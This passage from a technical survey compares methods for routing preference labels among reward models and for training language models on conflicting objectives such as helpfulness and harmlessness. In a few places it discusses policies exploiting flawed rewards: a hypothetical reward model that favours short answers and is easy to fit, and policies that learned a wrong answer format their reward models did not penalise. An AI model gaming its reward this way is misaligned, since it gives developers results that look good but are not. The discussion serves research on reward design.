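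The pool of reward models also limits what these results show. All four were chat models that scored answers by raw likelihood, a method that lowered similar models' accuracy on RM-Bench by 6 to 14 points. Routing may help more when the reward models are weak and uneven than when they are good. When the policy and all four reward models had about 30 billion parameters, LASeR won 54.4% of comparisons against the best single reward model, a smaller margin than in the main experiment.

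### BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu tested routing with four reward models that developers had trained for the purpose. They also saw three weaknesses in LASeR. It uses one reward model to label a whole batch, even if the prompts need different ones. Its router starts with no information about the reward models. In their tests, LinUCB often kept choosing the same reward model after a few batches. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and learns in two stages.

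The offline stage takes place before the policy trains. All four reward models judge 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, and the router records which models were right. A language model with 135 million parameters then learns to turn a prompt and its two answers into an embedding $h$, and each reward model $n$ gets a vector $e_n$ of the same length. Their product, $h^\top e_n$, estimates how reliable that reward model is on that pair. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but here it compares reward models instead of answers:

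$$-\log \sigma\big(h^\top e_n - h^\top e_{n'}\big)$$

In this formula, $n$ is a reward model that judged the pair correctly and $n'$ is one that judged it incorrectly. A second loss, with less weight, trains the router to predict whether each reward model is right, so the router also learns from pairs on which all four reward models agree.

The answers also help in choosing a reward model. If one answer is long and wrong and the other is short and right, a reward model that favors long answers is a bad choice, but this can't be known from the prompt alone.

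The online stage runs while the policy trains and uses Thompson sampling, another way to balance trying different reward models against relying on the best one. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version for routing questions among language models. The router counts each model's successes and failures, uses those counts to sample a plausible success rate for each model, and picks the model with the highest sampled rate. This version ignores the question, so it learns only each model's average accuracy.

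BayesianRouter's version predicts feedback from the embedding $h$. For each reward model, it keeps a normal distribution over the weights used in that prediction and draws one set of weights from it. It then picks the model with the highest predicted feedback and updates only that model's distribution.

In the example with two options, suppose each option's starting distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the feedback noise also has a variance of 1. After feedback of 0.8, option 1 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.707, the same two numbers as in LinUCB. Option 2, which has not been tried, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. LinUCB would make the same choice every time for a given $\alpha$, but Thompson sampling picks option 1 about 63% of the time. Once each option has had 20 batches, with average feedback of 0.8 for option 1 and 0.5 for option 2, Thompson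 sampling picks option 1 about 82% of the time. With the same averages after 200 batches each, it picks option 1 over 99% of the time.

The online stage uses the vectors $e_n$ from the offline stage as its starting means. Wu and Lu set the starting variance to 0.02, which shows strong trust in the offline results. In the one-number example, a variance that small is equivalent to 50 batches of experience.

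### BayesianRouter's results

The first three columns give win rates against the starting policy, and the last two give accuracy.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model on each test | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
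| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

LASeR does worse than the best single reward model on all five tests. It does about as well as the average single model, so a developer could expect similar results from picking one of the four at random and using it throughout.

This contradicts the results of Nguyen and colleagues, but the set-ups differ in several ways that could explain it. Wu and Lu's reward models were closer in quality, so choosing well among them mattered less. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama3.2-3B, was the best on four of the five tests. Their policy also went through the prompts only once, so LASeR had about 470 batches on GSM8K to learn from, compared with about 4,200 in the original experiments. Methods also often do worse when the developers of a rival method run them.

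BayesianRouter slightly outperforms the best single reward model on all five tests. The gap is 2 prompts out of 80 on MT-Bench, 7 out of 500 on Arena-Hard and 15 questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but a lead on all five tests is stronger evidence, especially because the comparison picks the best single model separately for each test. Neither stage alone consistently beats the best single model.

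For each pair, BayesianRouter needs the embedding and one reward model's output. With a pool of eight reward models, training with BayesianRouter was faster than training with a majority vote or with the slowest reward model alone. LASeR was slightly faster still, because it reuses embeddings from the policy.

### Routing on unfamiliar data

The offline router depends on its labelled pairs, so Wu and Lu also tested it on pairs from a different source. On HelpSteer3, which supplied part of its training data, the reward models it chose picked the better answer 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, which it was not trained on, they did so 87.92% of the time, compared with 87.65% for the best single model, a difference of about 8 pairs out of 2,939.

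Both tests leave out pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%. The offline router closed almost half of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router on familiar data, but about 2% on unfamiliar data.

| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, best single model overall | 84.3 | 68.4 | 81.2 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
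| Best of the four in each domain | 84.3 | 70.9 | 90.1 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| Offline router | 84.9 | 65.6 | 86.8 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

A list that assigns one reward model to each domain would have beaten the router in every domain except factuality, where it would have trailed by half a point. Such a list requires labelled examples from each domain and a way to tell which domain a prompt belongs to. For a developer who has both, the list is a simple baseline that a learned router should have to beat.

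The online stage is meant to correct the offline router on unfamiliar prompts. In Wu and Lu's smaller experiment with known labels, the two stages together labeled 88.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 87.9% for the offline stage alone. The improvement again amounts to only about 9 pairs.

### Does a low training loss identify a good reward model?

Both routers score a reward model by the policy's training loss on that reward model's labels. A low loss means that the policy fits the labels easily, but the labels may still be wrong.

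Suppose one reward model always prefers the shorter answer, and another checks the maths. The length rule is simple to learn, so after one update the policy might have a scaled margin of 1 on the length model's labels and 0.2 on the maths model's, giving DPO losses of 0.31 and 0.60. The lower loss would give the length model better feedback, so it would label more batches, even if its labels were no better than guessing.

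On reasoning tasks, LASeR's loss includes a term that is low when the policy already assigns high probability to the preferred answers. This term favours reward models that prefer answers the policy was already likely to write. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the router could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

Wu and Lu acknowledge the problem but argue that a reward model that merely agrees with the policy keeps a low loss only on a narrow range of answers. Because the router keeps trying other reward models, the policy soon moves outside that range and the loss rises. They also argue that a good reward model gives consistent labels, which the policy can fit with a lower and steadier loss than the contradictory labels of a poor one.

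Neither reply covers the length model. Its labels are perfectly consistent, and they stay easy to fit because answers will differ in length however much the policy changes. The argument from consistency therefore applies to erratic reward models but not to reliably wrong ones.

There is some evidence that the loss tracks correctness. In the experiment with known labels, choosing reward models at random gave 84.5% correct labels, and choosing them by training loss, without the offline stage, gave 85.7%. The best single model would have given 87.7%. The loss is an imperfect guide partly because some pairs are harder to fit than others, whichever reward model labels them. BayesianRouter already compares each pair's loss with the average for its batch. When Wu and Lu instead compared it with the losses that all four reward models' labels would have produced on the same pair, the share of correct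 labels rose to 87.7%. That comparison requires running every reward model, which gives up the main compute saving of routing. A version that ran only three reached 87.4%.

So the loss can be a useful guide when the reward models are all fairly good. These four were right on 78% to 88% of the pairs, and none was a deliberately simple or flattering model like the one in the example.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the training loss with feedback based on correctness. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if not) from the preferred answer's. Policies trained with correctness feedback averaged 73.87, below the 76.32 with the training loss.

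This doesn't show that the loss is a better guide than correctness. The result is close to 73.62, the average for the four reward models used alone, which is what we would expect if the feedback barely influenced the choice. In many pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the difference is zero whichever reward model chose between them. The average for a batch therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of its prompts. A better test would count only the pairs with exactly one right answer and reward each model for the share it judged correctly.

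Their tests with bad reward signals are more encouraging. When they added random noise to the reward models' scores, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy, while cycling through the models in order lost 1.6. In another test, they replaced the reward models with automatic metrics, some of which had little relation to human judgements. When they added more of these irrelevant metrics, LASeR lost 0.13 points and the fixed order lost 2.15. But random noise makes labels inconsistent and hard to fit, and irrelevant metrics may do the same. A direct test would add a reward model that is consistent but wrong, such as one that always prefers the shorter answer, and count how often the router chooses it.

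### Routing to a stronger judge

Some routers choose between a judge that needs little compute and one that needs more, and learn from something other than the policy's loss. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and sends only the uncertain ones to a strong language model. This worked better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The method can't catch mistakes that the fast model makes confidently, because those pairs never reach the strong judge.

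*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, a router that chooses whether a judge reasons before giving its verdict. In tests with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, reasoning helped most in maths and coding. In safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. RACER learns from labelled pairs when reasoning is worth the extra computation, while keeping average computation within a budget.

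RACER also prepares for a change in the mix of prompts, the problem that nearly wiped out the offline router's advantage on RewardBench 2. During training, it gives more weight to pairs that it currently gets wrong:

$$\text{weight} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\bar{r} - r}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ is the average over the batch, and $\tau$ controls the strength of the effect. With $\tau = 1$, a wrongly judged pair counts 2.7 times as much as a correctly judged one. RACER similarly gives extra weight to expensive pairs when it checks the budget. Zhang and colleagues report that RACER balances accuracy and cost better than other routers when the data changes. Since the method only reweights pairs in the training data, it can prepare the router for a different mix of familiar prompts but not for kinds of prompts missing from that data.

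### A language model as the router

A language model can also choose a reward model based on its description. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 a library of reward tools with descriptions. For each prompt, GPT-5 picks a tool or, if none fits, adds one by downloading a reward model from the internet or writing a verifier.

The test of the choosing step used about 400 prompts from RewardBench 2 and 50 scalar reward models. For each prompt, the chosen model's four scores were converted into probabilities, and the prompt counted as passed if the right answer's probability was more than half.

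| Method | Prompts passed |
|---|---|
| Average score of all 50 reward models | 51.5% |
| A random reward model for each prompt | 78.4% |
| Best single reward model | 87.2% |
| Average score of the top two reward models | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o chooses | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.1 chooses | 90.4% |
| Perfect choice | 93.5% |

GPT-5.1 closed about half the gap between the best single reward model and a perfect choice for each prompt, far more than Wu and Lu's offline router did on unfamiliar data. It beat the best single model by 13 prompts, mostly on factuality, precise instructions and maths, where that model was weakest.

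One reason for caution is that the reward models' descriptions may mention their benchmark results, in which case GPT-5.1 could learn from them which models tend to do well on this test. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on what developers write about their own models. GPT-5.1 also read the four answers before choosing a reward model, but the comparison doesn't include how accurately it judges the answers itself. The collapse when all 50 models' scores are averaged is weak evidence about conflict, because the models' scores have different units and the pass mark depends on the size of the gaps.

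Feng and colleagues then trained policies on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that standardises the rewards of all the answers to the same prompt. Standardising removes differences in the offset and scale of reward models' scores, so GRPO is well suited to routing as long as one tool scores all the answers to a prompt.

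| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as the judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| A fixed reward for each task, chosen by hand | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR had the highest average score with both policies, and it used about a fifth as many GPT-5 tokens as a setup where GPT-5 judged every answer. Replacing the tool RLAR chose with a random one from the library lowered results on almost every test, so the choice of tool matters.

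Much of the advantage over the Skywork model comes simply from having verifiers. With Qwen, training on any of three scalar reward models reduced the GSM8K score to zero. The policies had learned to write their final answers in the format of another maths dataset, and the reward models hadn't penalised this. A verifier that checks for the answer in the required format catches the mistake.

The rewards chosen by hand are the simplest form of routing. They use a match with the known answer for maths, test programs for code, and suitable scores for translation and chat. With Qwen, they achieved about 85% of RLAR's improvement over the untrained policy. With Llama, they made the policy worse, and its GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 42.4 even though the reward for those problems was whether the answer was right. This drop suggests unstable training, so the comparison with Llama is weak evidence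 about which way of choosing rewards is better.

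## Training when the objectives themselves conflict

Two reward models can disagree even though neither is wrong. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a user asking a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. A helpfulness model should score the complete answer higher, and a harmlessness model the refusal. Someone has to decide how much each aim counts, because picking the more accurate model can't resolve the conflict.

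### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Improving a policy on the front on one objective makes it worse on another. The scores below are invented.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 65 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 90 |
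| D | 60 | 60 |

B dominates D, so switching from D to B sacrifices neither quality. A, B and C are all on the front, so choosing among them means giving up some of one quality to get more of the other.

Maximising a weighted sum can't find every policy on the front. If the two weights add up to 1, B always totals 65, while at least one of A and C totals 70 or more. A developer who wants a balanced policy would therefore never get B this way.

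Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a language model. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out that a better starting model or better data could improve every objective at once. They therefore compare the fronts that different methods reach under the same conditions.

### Gradient conflict

Training changes a policy in small steps, and each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small step improves it fastest. Two objectives' gradients conflict when a small step along one gradient worsens the other objective.

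Suppose a policy has only two adjustable parameters. Summary quality improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and brevity in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The effect of a step on an objective is the dot product of the step and that objective's direction. A step of (1, 0), the best direction for summary quality, changes brevity by 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the two objectives conflict.

| Weights on quality and brevity | Combined step | Effect on quality | Effect on brevity |
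|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.68, 0.16) | +0.68 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.20, 0.40) | +0.20 | +0.20 |

With a weight of 0.2 on brevity and 0.8 on the other objective, brevity gets worse even though its weight is positive. Both objectives improve when brevity's weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, which includes equal weights.

Gradients can therefore conflict even when the policy isn't on the Pareto front. If they pointed in exactly opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no small step could improve both objectives, and the policy would be what researchers call Pareto-critical. Every policy on the front is Pareto-critical, but so are some policies off it, where a much larger change might still improve every objective.

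### How earlier methods set the trade-off

A developer who combines scores in a fixed weighted sum chooses the weights before training and has to train again to get a different trade-off. ArmoRM instead uses a gate that sets the weights for each prompt. The gate learns these weights from preference pairs, so the people who labelled the pairs in effect choose the weights.

Safe RLHF puts a limit on harm instead of combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one score. Annotators compare each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harm labels. Training on the safe and unsafe marks pushes the cost of safe answers below zero and the cost of unsafe answers above it. This gives the cost a fixed zero, which Bradley-Terry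 scores normally lack and which is needed to set a limit.

Training then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays at or below a threshold $d$. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and $d$ is 0. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the risky answer wins by 2.5 to 1.5. With $\lambda$ = 2, the cautious answer wins by 3 to 1.

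In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses how much harm to allow, and training adjusts the weight on harmlessness to keep the model within that limit. In human evaluations, three rounds of Safe RLHF made a 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and less harmful.

However, the limit applies only to the average, so four answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 4. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also takes a lot of memory and computation because it trains three models.

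Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) brings weighted sums to DPO. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, first train a reward model for one aim, such as harmlessness. They then train the policy on helpfulness pairs with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l) - w_{\text{harmless}}\,\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)}{w_{\text{helpful}}}\right)$$

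Here $y_w$ is the more helpful answer, $r$ is the harmlessness score, and $s$ is the log-probability ratio from the ordinary DPO loss. Suppose 73% of annotators find answer A more helpful than B, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1, but the harmlessness model scores B 2 points higher. With equal weights, the combined gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The policy should therefore make B relatively more likely, even though most annotators find A more helpful.

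In theory, MODPO produces the same best policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. In a safety experiment, training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. On simulated preferences, MODPO did about as well as reinforcement learning and consistently better than adding weighted DPO losses. The developer still has to choose weights before each run.

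Rewarded soups leave the choice until after training. Ramé and colleagues trained one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then mixed the policies' parameters:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the mixture. Changing $\lambda$ requires no further training, so a user could choose its value. Ramé and colleagues object to fixing the trade-off beforehand partly because that leaves the decision to engineers.

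They tested rewarded soups on summaries, with one reward model for completeness and one for factuality. They compared fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. For news, the area was 0.367 with rewarded soups and 0.340 with separate training runs on weighted sums of the two rewards. For Reddit posts, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186, respectively. Rewarded soups therefore needed only two training runs to come close to the results of many. But when Zhou and colleagues mixed policies trained with DPO, the results were consistently worse than MODPO's.

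### Correcting each step: RACO

None of these methods corrects individual steps for gradient conflict. RACO does, and it needs no separate reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, describe each training step as follows:

1. Take a batch of pairs with a separate label for each objective. For summaries, annotators pick the better one, and the shorter one wins on brevity.
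2. Compute a DPO loss for each objective and its gradient $g_i$.
3. Average the gradients using the developer's weights $w_i$. The result is $g_0$.
4. Find a correction with conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. Among all steps within a set distance of $g_0$, CAGrad finds the one that gives the most improvement to whichever objective improves least. The correction is a mixture of the gradients in proportions $p_i$.
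5. Clip the proportions so that no $p_i$ is larger than $w_i$.
6. Rescale the correction, add it to $g_0$ and update the policy.

As a formula, the corrected gradient is

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}, \qquad \tilde{G} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the uncorrected step changed quality by +0.68 and brevity by −0.28. With $c$ = 0.5, CAGrad adds a correction entirely in the brevity direction, and the changes become +0.47 and +0.07. With $c$ = 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues used for some of their models, brevity barely changes.

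Without clipping, CAGrad can put most of the correction on an objective the developer cares little about. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts whose labels are opposite under the two objectives, which the developer weights at 5% and 95%. At the start, CAGrad gives 69% of the correction to the 5% objective, and clipping reduces this to about 14%. The table shows the losses after 100 steps, where lower is better.

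| Method | Loss on the 5% objective | Loss on the 95% objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| No correction | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Clipping brings the result closer to the developer's weights, but training without any correction matches them best. In this example, the correction helps only if the developer wants more protection for the neglected objective than the weights provide.

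Clipping also doesn't always limit an objective's influence to its weight, which is what Chen and colleagues intend it to do. In the quality and brevity example, the correction consists entirely of the brevity gradient. Clipping that gradient's proportion from 1 to 0.2 changes nothing, because the rescaling in step 6 restores the correction's original magnitude.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is Pareto-critical and that the gradient of the weighted loss there is zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss settles at the same kind of point, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO reaches better trade-offs. RACO can still do better in practice, because a neural network has many such points and training usually stops before reaching one. The proof also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches. A second theorem,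 for two objectives, shows that clipping never weakens CAGrad's guaranteed per-step reduction in the weighted loss.

### RACO's results on summaries and safety

The experiments compare RACO with two other methods that train directly on preference pairs. One uses a weighted sum of DPO losses, and the other, AMoPO, adjusts the weights during training.

The first task was to write good but short summaries. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, annotators preferred the longer summary, so the quality and brevity labels disagreed. On these pairs, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same effect on the DPO loss as reversing 20% of the labels. This weakens the preference the policy learns but doesn't change its direction.

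On 2,000 held-out pairs, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each policy favoured the better summary and the shorter one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unequal weights, the other two methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other. RACO improved both and had the best Pareto front for both the Qwen and Llama policies.

On a pair with opposed labels, the two scores always add up to 1, so no method can raise both. RACO's joint improvement must come from pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one. This is an advantage, because a policy can learn from those pairs without giving up quality or brevity. But the scores are based on existing summaries, so they don't show whether the policy's own summaries became both better and shorter.

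In a second experiment, two judge models scored new summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts for quality and faithfulness to the source. RACO again had the better Pareto front, especially when the weights were very unequal.

On the safety task, Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness labels. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the other two methods. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight, RACO won between 47.0% and 71.1% of comparisons, and it was below 50% in three of the eight match-ups. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it won all eight match-ups, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, its win rate in one match-up was only 43.4%.

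These win rates fit multiples of 1/166, which suggests about 166 judgements per match-up. With so few, any rate between about 42% and 58% could be due to chance. RACO was clearly ahead in half of the match-ups at equal weights and half at a helpfulness weight of 0.8.

A single win rate also hides the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because GPT-5.1, the judge, was instructed to put harmlessness first. When harmlessness had a high weight in training, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless than those of the other methods but much more helpful, and this judge would tend to rate them lower. Chen and colleagues also chose $c$ separately for different models, between 0.4 and 0.8. This tuning may have given RACO a small advantage over plain weighted losses, which have no such setting.

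### Rewards that collapse in group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used with RLAR, standardises rewards within each group of answers to a prompt. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers an answer's probability. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before standardising.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sum can lose information. Suppose there are two answers per prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1 for one prompt and 0 and 2 for another, the advantages after normalisation are −0.71 and 0.71 for both prompts. The answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than the answer that earns only one.

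This happens only between groups. If three answers to the same prompt have total rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their advantages are −1, 0 and 1, so the answer that satisfies both rewards still gets the most credit.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

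Here $r_{k,j}$ is reward $k$ for answer $j$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71. As a last step, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which keeps these differences between prompts.

GDPO doesn't resolve a true conflict, though. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO preserves the difference, but its normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward and the opposite for the other, so each answer's two values still add up to zero.

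### GDPO's results

In a test of tool use, one reward checked the format of the policy's output and the other checked whether it called the right tools. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO, averaged over five runs. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting.

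A simpler fix is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, which also makes totals of 0 and 2 give a larger training signal than totals of 0 and 1. But without the division, the smaller policy never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness may have dominated the sum. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, and some of its advantage over GRPO may come from that rescaling alone. The experiment didn't test this by running GRPO with rescaled rewards.

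In maths, the policy got one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Policy | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
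| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO on both measures for all three policies, but the policies are still less accurate than before training. The gaps of 2 or 3 points for the larger policies also amount to less than one problem on the 30-problem test.

GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of five maths tests and three policies, but it was more accurate in only ten. This may be because normalising each reward separately changes the trade-off between length and accuracy. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough. In GRPO's sum, being too long lowers an answer's score as much as being wrong. In GDPO, being too long lowers it by 4.0 and being wrong by 1.9, because GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is small when failures are rare.

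The weights also had less influence than a developer might expect. Models trained with either method earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With this rule and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter policy solved 57.7% of AIME problems, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. It beat the starting model on both accuracy and length in all five maths tests. The starting model was therefore not on the Pareto front, and some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and brevity came from rewarding short answers that were wrong.

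In coding, with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, models trained with GDPO passed a share of test cases 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than models trained with GRPO. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two groups passed about the same share, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer bugs and were less often too long.

Other teams have started to use GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent. This shows that the method is practical, but adoption alone isn't independent evidence that it works better.

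### Who chooses the trade-off

| Method | What sets the trade-off | Who chooses it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights on the rewards | The developer, before each run |
| Safe RLHF | A limit on average harm | The developer, before training |
| MODPO | Weights on the objectives | The developer, before each run |
| Rewarded soups | Proportions for mixing policies | The developer or user, after training |
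| RACO | Weights and the size of the correction | The developer, before each run |
| GDPO | Weights and the design of the rewards | The developer, before each run |

The 2026 methods improve on simple ways of adding up objectives, but the papers don't show that these methods beat the earlier alternatives. RACO outperformed weighted DPO losses, as MODPO had in 2023, but the experiments don't compare RACO with MODPO. Liu and colleagues compare GDPO only with versions of GRPO. Neither paper tests its method against Safe RLHF or rewarded soups.

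The choice of method therefore depends mostly on what the developer knows beforehand. Safe RLHF suits a developer who can say how much harm is acceptable but not how to weigh harm against helpfulness. Rewarded soups suit a developer whose users want different trade-offs. RACO and GDPO suit a developer who already has weights in mind. That developer should still train with several sets of weights and measure each objective separately, because the maths results show that halving a weight may change almost nothing.
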